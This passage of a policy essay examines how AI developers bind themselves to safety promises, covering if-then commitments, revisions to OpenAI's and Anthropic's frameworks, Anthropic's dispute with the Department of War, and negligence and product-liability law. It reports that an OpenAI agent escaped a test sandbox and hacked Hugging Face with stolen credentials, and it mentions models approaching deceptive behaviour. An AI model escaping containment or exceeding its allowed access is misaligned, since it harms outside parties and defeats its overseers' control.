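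Not building is the strongest of these commitments because nobody has to detect a breach or collect a penalty. It also keeps the company from gaining customers and revenue that depend on the unsafeguarded system, which would later create pressure to reverse the decision. But it does less to prevent building in the future, because a company that declines this year keeps its staff, its chips and most of its knowledge, and can decide differently next year.

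Law is potentially the strongest of the weaker forms of binding, because the company cannot repeal it. But legislators have so far mostly required AI companies to publish a safety policy, without specifying what safeguards it must contain. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as enacted in 2025, also penalises large developers for not following their own safety policies, but it caps the fine at $1 million per violation, a small sum compared with what a leading AI company could expect to earn from a major product.

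### If-then commitments

The leading companies' promises are mostly *if-then commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer names a dangerous capability, called a tripwire, in advance and promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model acquires it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays release or further development until they are.

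Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire is a model's ability to talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and the threshold might be a better than 10 per cent chance of success. Once a model crossed the tripwire, the developer could release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such help, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Nobody can safely run the full experiment, so testers set the model easier tasks, such as questions about biology. If it fails those, it is probably well short of the tripwire.

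People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still accept the same advance commitment, because it restricts developers little if the capability never appears. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

An if-then commitment requires a developer to add safeguards if a model reaches a specified capability threshold. For most dangerous capabilities, those safeguards are an added expense. If a capability pays only without safeguards, however, requiring them removes the reason to sell it, so the commitment becomes a conditional promise not to build it. But companies set their thresholds by how much harm a model could do, so an ordinary fleet of fast office agents might never reach one, even if safeguards would make it unprofitable.

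Karnofsky saw voluntary promises as prototypes for regulation, which would eventually have to be stricter than the rules companies write for themselves. He didn't expect the promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

### Google and OpenAI

Google made a simpler, unconditional promise. In 2018 it faced an outcry over its work for the US Defense Department on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. According to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, Google let the contract lapse and committed not to develop weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Love, Solon and Alba reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025) that these commitments appeared under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue".

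Google removed that passage on 4 February 2025. In its new principles, it promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the change by arguing that the technology had evolved since 2018, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that they also wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

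Google replaced a refusal to build with a promise about use. The refusal had lasted almost seven years, but the company ended it by editing a web page. Google noted that technology had changed, but its other reasons were about why building had become more valuable. It gave no sign that weapons had become easier to oversee.

OpenAI's commitment to safeguards includes conditions for revising it. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. But OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment,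 and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its own safeguards at a "more protective" level.

These conditions are sensible for a rare exception, but with a safeguard-incompatible capability, a rival running without safeguards is the normal case, since the capability's whole advantage lies in outpacing rivals. An exception for careless rivals would therefore cover most situations in which the promise was supposed to matter. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the conditions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical capabilities.

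In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting it, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems and its Astra model had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

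Not all of these changes loosened the rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent overhead in computing power. A safeguard that took a fifth of the 30 in the earlier example would leave 24, so a penalty of just over 6 would be enough to deter a developer from dropping it. OpenAI's willingness to accept this overhead is encouraging, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if a safeguard took nearly all of the payoff.

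### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's case is the most instructive, because many people took its promise to be binding and the company has explained at length why it changed the promise. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability to levels of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outran its safety procedures.

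In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how the exception to Anthropic's pause commitment grew. In the first version of the policy, from 2023, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the pause commitment altogether.

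Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it lacked good evidence that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no single company could meet some of the later requirements, including security against the most capable state attackers, which a report from the research organisation RAND calls "currently not possible".

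Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. It promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, but only while the lead lasts. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In other situations, it "would strongly consider" pausing.

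In both situations, Anthropic would gain relatively little by dropping safeguards, because it is either well ahead or facing equally careful rivals. That makes the current promise more believable than the old one, but it no longer applies under the competitive pressure that makes safeguards hardest to keep. Anthropic kept its unconditional commitment to protections already in place against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it says it introduced those protections at reasonable cost.

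The companies' record so far fits the backward calculation well. They have kept the safeguards they could afford and given up or qualified promises that threatened to cost them much more. But three companies are a small sample, and the same pattern would appear if they had simply learnt which promises were worth making.

### Learning or giving way

Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the revision, argues that the revision mostly reflected learning. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he accepts that Anthropic had let people believe it was "binding ourselves to the mast", but says he had always expected the policy to change substantially. He credits the old version with getting many departments to cooperate on making the models harder to trick into helping with weapons, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. This didn't require an unbreakable promise, because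 the embarrassment of missing an ambitious but achievable public goal was enough of an incentive.

Karnofsky's most important criticism is that the pause commitment distorted Anthropic's judgement about risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, so staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable calls, but any company can avoid a penalty either by keeping its promise or by deciding that the promise doesn't yet apply. If the company does its own testing, a higher penalty also makes it more tempting to decide that the promise doesn't apply. So a penalty above 29 is not enough unless somebody else decides whether the threshold has been reached.

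In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Another said people had made career decisions based on the pause commitment. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this but he had seen few specifics. Another complaint was that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed itself to anything.

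That complaint is right about the form of the promise. Under the current policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them. The board first consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to provide independent oversight, but this consultation does not give the trust a veto.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic's revision was justified. A change of mind counts as learning if it rests on something the company didn't know when it made the promise. Competition hardly qualifies, because the temptation to keep up with rivals was the reason for wanting a binding promise, and Karnofsky had warned about it in 2024. The ambiguity of the thresholds is better evidence of learning, but it is a reason to define them more clearly, or to let outsiders judge whether they have been met. It doesn't by itself justify dropping the commitment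 to pause. Anthropic defends that step by also claiming that pausing alone would make the world less safe by letting less careful developers take the lead.

Williams and Freund initially criticised Anthropic's weaker promise but came to think it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't honour. Outsiders need to know which safeguards they can rely on. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced alongside it.

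Frequent revision also lets standards slip without anyone deciding to lower them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that in 2020 people might have chosen deceptive behaviour, or a model pretending to share its developers' aims, as tripwires. Models have since done or nearly done such things, and development has continued. Those tripwires may have been poor choices, but people who write new ones after each advance will tend to treat whatever current models do as acceptable.

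### Emergencies

Binding rules can do harm in situations their makers didn't foresee. Elster quotes Spinoza's praise for the Persians, whose kings could not repeal an established law, with a reference to the Book of Daniel. But in that story, King Darius signs a decree against praying to anyone but himself, then discovers that his officials designed it to trap Daniel. He spends a day trying to save Daniel but has to throw him to the lions because he cannot repeal the decree.

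An AI developer might similarly find that a capability it had sworn off was the only defence against an attack. Escape clauses address this, but they are open to abuse. Suppose a true emergency arises in 5 per cent of years, and the developer invokes its clause in all of those years and in 30 per cent of the others. Only about 15 per cent of its invocations would then be for true emergencies.

Making the clause unpleasant to use should reduce abuse. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, originally suggested that a company using such a clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now doubts that this announcement would cause much alarm, because the evidence of danger would probably be too ambiguous. Requiring an outside body to approve each exception would be a stronger check, provided the body could act quickly enough.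 The main difficulty with refusing to build a system is delay, because a developer that reverses its decision may not be able to finish the system before the emergency is over.

### Promises that rivals cannot check

Schelling's buyer gets his price because the seller can see the bet. If an AI developer's rivals can't tell whether it is keeping its promise, they have no reason to respond to it. This is a problem for commitments meant to restrain an industry. A company that wants only to restrain itself needs only the people enforcing its commitment to know about it, as Ulysses needed only his crew to know about the ropes.

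Verification is still limited. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures, not outcomes. A refusal to build a capability may be even harder to confirm, since it is easier for a company to demonstrate a system it has built than to prove that it has no such system in a private data centre.

Conditional promises depend heavily on evidence about competitors. Anthropic's second promise to delay applies only if the company has strong evidence about all its relevant competitors. If there were four, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four would do so would be 41 per cent.

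Even a promise that everyone can verify may not restrain rivals. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity. A rule that applied to every developer would remove that opportunity and might also make some of these capabilities worth building with their safeguards on. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each agreed threshold. OpenAI has not yet specified where the thresholds would lie or how a developer would pass, so for now no one could establish that a company had broken the rule.

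## The case for judging use rather than building

A trained AI model that nobody runs is a file on a disk and can't hurt anyone. Before it can, somebody has to connect it to tools, give it a task and decide which checks to leave on. People who would judge use rather than building think only these later decisions can be right or wrong. In their view, refusing to build and binding oneself in advance both make developers act on guesses about systems that don't yet exist.

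### Building in order to find out

A capability usually has many uses. An agent that quickly finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its records system or help a criminal break into it, and its builder doesn't choose which. With most tools, such as kitchen knives, the law punishes people who misuse them, not their makers. Things with almost no harmless use are sometimes treated differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids its member states even to develop chemical weapons. Someone who judges use rather than building can accept a few bans like this, but will want good evidence that nobody could put the thing to good use.

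That evidence is hard to get in advance. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the full model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had learned more from experience with smaller versions than from its first guesses.

Suppose a developer thinks a system is equally likely to prove safe, with a value of 10, or dangerous, causing a loss of 20 if anyone uses it. Releasing it untested has an expected value of 5 − 10, or −5. Building it, testing it and shelving it if it fails has an expected value of 5, less the cost of the work. Even if the developer released 40 per cent of the systems that failed, the expected value would be 5 − 4, or 1, before that cost.

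A capability that pays only without safeguards leaves much less room for error. If the system is worth only 1 when people run it safely, building and testing it has an expected value of 0.5. Releasing 5 per cent of the failures would reduce that to zero, as would a 2.5 per cent chance that the test itself causes the loss of 20.

### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for focusing on use in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people worked out how to use them. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the products companies build with it, and organisations' slow adoption of those products. They argue that most of the benefits and risks arise when people use AI. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which gives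 companies and regulators time to add controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a request is misuse depends on its context. A developer can't tell from a request for a persuasive email whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so trying to block every harmful request would block many harmless ones too. They would put the main defences downstream, in places such as email filters and web browsers. They prefer *resilience*, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, to policies that limit who can build powerful models. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce and concentrate the technology in a few companies, whose failures would then matter more.

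Narayanan and Kapoor also expect careless companies to lose money. This has been roughly true of self-driving cars. Uber sold its self-driving business after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a woman along a street. But a crash is easy to see and to trace to its operator. The agent fleet described earlier was profitable because strangers bore the damage, and a market doesn't discourage that unless somebody makes the owner pay. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation is needed in such cases, so their view is compatible with strict rules on how companies run AI.

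Judging use rather than building is less useful when the state runs the system, because the state also writes the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expressly leave military AI out of their analysis, and the argument over use and building has been fiercest there.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using Anthropic's Claude models by 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the terms for military customers allowed them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Only the contract enforced these two limits. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, the company could not see how the Department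 used it, alter it or shut it down.

In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

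Amodei refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objected to mass surveillance on principle because it threatens basic liberties even where it is legal. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved, was more limited. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI is not reliable enough to run them and that the guardrails they need don't exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Department to make them more reliable, but the Department had not accepted.

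On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Emil Michael, an under secretary, called Anthropic a "hostile party", and Hegseth signed the formal determination a day later. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

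### Two ways of judging use

Neither side thought it was wrong to build Claude. They disagreed about who should judge its use.

In the Department's view, that is the government's job. Voters choose the president, Congress and the courts limit what the armed forces may do, and a software supplier should not add limits of its own. Michael's memo described Anthropic's terms as an "operational veto". The worry was partly practical. According to Michael, Anthropic had at one point suggested that the Department could phone the company for permission to make an exception, and nobody would want to rely on that during a missile attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

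The practical worry was weaker than the Department first suggested. Anthropic could not interfere with a model already in use, and the Department later dropped its claim that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission as far as the company knew. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that a Pentagon spokesman also denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. If so, the limits would have hardly hindered the Department, and it was mainly fighting over the principle.

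The weakness of that principle is that "lawful" is a low standard for a new technology. Amodei's point about purchased records is a good example, since nobody drafted the privacy laws with such tools in mind. For autonomous weapons, the main American safeguard has been a Department directive, first issued in 2012, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Department can rewrite its own directives. A rule of "any lawful use" therefore lets the buyer decide which safeguards it needs, even though the buyer gains speed by dropping them.

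Anthropic held that the builder should have a say too, because it knows how its models fail. That seems right about reliability, at least until the customer has tested the model as thoroughly as the builder has. It is less obvious that a company should get to decide what surveillance is acceptable in a democracy, although nobody has to help with something they think is wrong.

But Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons would disappear if the models became reliable enough and somebody devised suitable guardrails. Those who want developers to refuse outright would say that Anthropic was offering to help create weapons it should rule out. That criticism is fair if the proposed research would have produced a working weapon first and left the guardrails for later, but not if the research was a search for guardrails. A developer that finds an adequate check before building has removed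 the main reason to refuse. It is unclear from Amodei's statement which kind of research he had in mind.

For general models, the best argument for judging use is that refusing to build a capability also rules out its ordinary uses. The skills that might help Claude control a weapon, such as interpreting images and making plans, also help it do office work. Refusing to build them would have been a clumsy way for Anthropic to avoid this dispute, because it would have had to give up most of its business to be sure that nobody could use Claude in a weapon.

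### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by anyone, whatever the motive |
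| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won and the designation fell | Anthropic lost and the designation stands |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, not openly insisting on contract terms. She found that the government had acted in substantial part because of Anthropic's public statements, which made its actions unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. The government had also denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Lin thought the official explanation implausible, partly because Hegseth had been ready to treat Claude as essential to national defence only days earlier. She added that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

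The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority assumed that Anthropic had good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no remote off switch, but the judges replied that it shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Department would have to keep installing new versions. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

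Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, since it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that otherwise any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat itself.

The rulings are compatible as readings of two statutes, and the appeals court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. They are harder to reconcile on motive, because the judges drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that, besides the designation, Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Together, the rulings let the Department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but they don't let it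 stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse considers a rehearing likely because the full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

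These cases concern what a government may do to a supplier, so they don't settle what a developer ought to build. They do show two problems with relying on control at the point of use. First, after delivery Anthropic had only the Department's promise, which the Department wanted to be released from, and a company avoids losing control of a system like this if it never builds it. Second, the appeals court's remark about training makes building and use harder to separate, because much of what a model will and won't do for its users depends on its developer's training choices.

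### The designer's duty under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already puts part of the duty on developers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Developers must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the customer to apply. The customer must then assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, though these people may not be able to do it well.

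A legal requirement that the design of a high-risk system let a person stop it in time comes close to a duty not to build capabilities that pay only without safeguards. If no design would allow this, the developer can't lawfully sell the system for a high-risk purpose, whatever the customer promises. The developer also can't defend itself by saying the customer was supposed to be careful, because the requirement applies to what the design makes possible.

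But the duty has large gaps. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The Act's list includes hiring and credit scoring but not securities trading or ordinary office work, so the duty would not cover most of the fast agents described earlier. Oversight must also be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, so developers can argue that a little is enough. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and it excludes systems built only for military or national security use, so it would not have helped Anthropic. Legislators have also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws.

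### Negligence and the missing bargee

American courts have long asked whether somebody should have taken a precaution. In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand explained when leaving a barge unattended is negligent. If the precaution costs B, the accident has probability P and the loss would be L, the owner is negligent when

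B < PL.

Hand concluded that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours. The case is a good model for AI oversight because the missing precaution was a person who could notice trouble and call for help.

Suppose a company sells an agent that manages other firms' computer networks. Running it without review gives the company an advantage of $3 million a year over slower rivals, and review would cost it $2.9 million of that. A serious failure would do $50 million of damage to outsiders. The chance of such a failure each year is 8 per cent without review and 1 per cent with it. Review therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.07 × $50 million, or $3.5 million, a year. Since this exceeds $2.9 million, a company that skips review is negligent.

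For a safeguard-incompatible capability like this one, the burden of keeping the safeguards (B in Hand's test) is close to the value of the whole project. Asking whether the company should have kept its safeguards is therefore almost the same as asking whether it should have built the system. A company that took Hand's test seriously would be left with $100,000 a year and would probably decide not to build the system.

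The result depends heavily on the estimates. If the chance of failure without review were 5 per cent, review would prevent only $2 million of expected loss. The company could then lawfully skip it, although outsiders would still bear an expected $2.5 million a year. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the harm it caused however careful it was, so it would bear that loss instead. The test also assumes that the company can pay. If it had only $20 million, skipping review at the original 8 per cent chance of failure would cost it an expected 0.08 × $20 million, or $1.6 million a year. That is less than the $2.9 million cost of review, so the threat of a lawsuit would not change its behaviour. Some of the $3 million may also be business taken from rivals, which benefits the company but not the public.

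Negligence law allows courts to examine decisions made long before an accident, so it does not support the view that only use matters. But people usually can't sue until somebody has been harmed, so negligence law offers poor protection against a catastrophic first accident.

### Machines that customers run without their guards

Product liability law deals more directly with design. In many American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided a foreseeable danger. For an agent that acts without review, the obvious alternative is one whose actions are reviewed. The maker would reply that the slower agent is a different product, just as a car is not an alternative design for a motorcycle. That reply has some force when a capability is incompatible with safeguards, because customers are buying the speed. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law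 many courts follow, accepts that a product can be so dangerous and so nearly useless that selling it at all is unreasonable, but courts have rarely ruled that way.

The strongest legal support for judging use is a New York case about a customer who disabled a safeguard, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). The manufacturer had sold a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate, and an employer cut a hole in the gate because it got in the way of production. A young worker's hand was badly injured. There was evidence that the manufacturer knew what the employer was doing, but the state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for changes that made a safe machine dangerous.

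Six years later, in *Lopez v. Precision Papers*, the same court considered a forklift with a detachable overhead guard. A load fell on a worker while the guard was off. The court let the case go to trial because a jury might find that the manufacturer had deliberately designed the forklift for use without its guard.

A safeguard-incompatible AI system is usually more like the forklift. Developers commonly include a setting that lets an agent proceed without approval, and if the product is worth its price only with that setting on, they can hardly claim they didn't expect customers to use it. Applying these cases to AI would extend them, and American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

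### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a failure that happened before release. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards they needed, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

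Bonta's complaint extends to how OpenAI "developed, trained and evaluated" its models, while most earlier state claims against the company are about what its chatbot did to the public. The Florida Attorney General's Office, for example, alleges that OpenAI released a harmful product because it put speed to market ahead of users' safety. If Bonta wins on the claim about development, a developer could break the law without releasing anything.

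OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. Every laboratory may have the problem, but that also makes it easier to foresee. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices.

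The legal theory is uncertain. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which in California means roughly an unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community. In 2017 a California appeals court used the same doctrine against former makers of lead paint, but it did so because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger, and making the paint would not have been enough. Bonta may similarly find it easier to prove that OpenAI ran its tests carelessly or misdescribed its precautions than that it was wrong to build the models.

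Even if the suit fails, the incident weakens the argument for building a system to find out whether it is dangerous, because that argument assumes testing is safe. Testing an agent that can act on the outside world is already a form of use, and the people at Hugging Face had no say in it. Developers can still defend building and testing, but only if they have working safeguards before the first test.

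### Builder, buyer and state

When something goes wrong, a builder can blame the buyer who switched off the checks. The buyer can answer that it did nothing illegal with a product sold for that purpose, and the state can complain that the companies knew far more than its regulators did. All of them may be right, because one party's blame doesn't reduce another's. If a mechanic returns a car knowing that its brakes don't work, and the owner also knows but drives it anyway and crashes, each is fully to blame.

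American negligence law contains a similar principle. If an act is careless because someone else might misbehave, that misbehaviour does not excuse the person who acted carelessly. The main danger in building a capability that pays only without safeguards is that customers will run it without them, so the builder is still to blame when they do.

It makes sense for each party to be responsible for what it is best placed to provide. The buyer chooses the task and can keep the system away from work where mistakes are irreversible. The state can require the same safeguards of every competitor, so that careful companies don't lose business to careless ones. Only the builder can decide whether the system can be stopped at all. If the system finishes acting before anyone can respond, the buyer can't supervise it, even after promising to in the contract.

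For most capabilities, people should mainly judge how a capability is used. A builder that supplies workable safeguards, tests them and doesn't encourage customers to remove them has done its share. But if the safeguards would take away the reason to buy the product, people will probably run it without them, and the builder has to decide before building it whether it can justify that.

The division is less clear when the state is the buyer, because the body that should set limits also wants the capability. That gives the builder's own judgement more weight, though it doesn't entitle a company to run military policy. Declining to supply something is a modest power, since the government can buy from another company or build the system itself. Amodei offered to help the Department move to another supplier, Lin held that the Department was free to choose one, and even Thayer, who supports the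 designation, accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

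## The case from defensive necessity

Even Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. The best argument for building capabilities that pay only without safeguards rests on that possibility. It holds that an attacker who has dropped its safeguards can act faster than a defender who keeps them, so the defender will lose, and that people whose job is to protect others have no right to choose that outcome.

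### A grid under attack

Suppose attackers send AI agents into the network that controls a country's electricity grid, and the agents seize a substation every 30 seconds. The grid operator has a defensive agent that can cut a substation off from the network in five seconds, but an engineer must approve each disconnection, which takes her two minutes. In an hour, the attackers seize 120 substations and the operator disconnects 30. If the defensive agent didn't need the engineer's approval, it could keep pace with the attackers.

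A person may accept extra danger to herself for the sake of a principle. A grid operator who does so accepts it on behalf of hospitals and households that were never asked. This is why defenders of the argument think refusing to build can be a failure of duty, and not just a costly choice. Their case rests on four premises:

1. The threat is real.
2. Speed decides the outcome.
3. No safer means would protect people well enough.
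4. The harm the system may do is proportionate to the harm it prevents.

Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66 per cent sure that all four are true.

The premise about speed is less obvious than it looks in the example. If the grid has only 120 substations, the attackers hold them all after an hour, but the engineer can disconnect every one within four hours. She is too slow only if the attackers can do lasting damage before then. If they need a day to wreck the transformers, the reviewed defence also works, though with less time to spare.

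The third premise can also be disputed. The operator might run the substations by hand, keep spare transformers, or have engineers approve a rule in advance for when to disconnect. Such a rule might itself be a safeguard, in which case the defender would not need an unsupervised system.

### Self-defence and supreme emergency

Almost everyone except strict pacifists thinks people may sometimes harm an attacker to save themselves or others. Parry and Frowe (2021), in *Self-defense*, give the example of a victim who can survive an attempted murder only by throwing a grenade at the attacker. They add that the grounds and limits of this permission are surprisingly hard to explain. Two of the usual limits are necessity, which rules out force when something less harmful would do, and proportionality.

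Necessity depends on who suffers the harm as well as how much there is. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, describes a victim who can either break an attacker's arm or injure an innocent bystander less severely. He thinks the victim should break the arm, because the attacker has made himself liable to harm and the bystander has not. This poses a problem for unsupervised systems. If the grid's defensive agent makes a mistake, it may black out a hospital or disable computers in another country, and the attackers may suffer nothing. The operator should therefore prefer a safer defence even if it is somewhat less effective overall.

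In war, proportionality requires that an act's likely good outweigh the bad it may cause. A separate rule, discrimination, forbids intentionally killing civilians. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, points out that people disagree about which deaths count as intended when a commander foresees but doesn't want them. An operator that intends no harm could run an unsupervised agent without violating the rule of discrimination and still act disproportionately.

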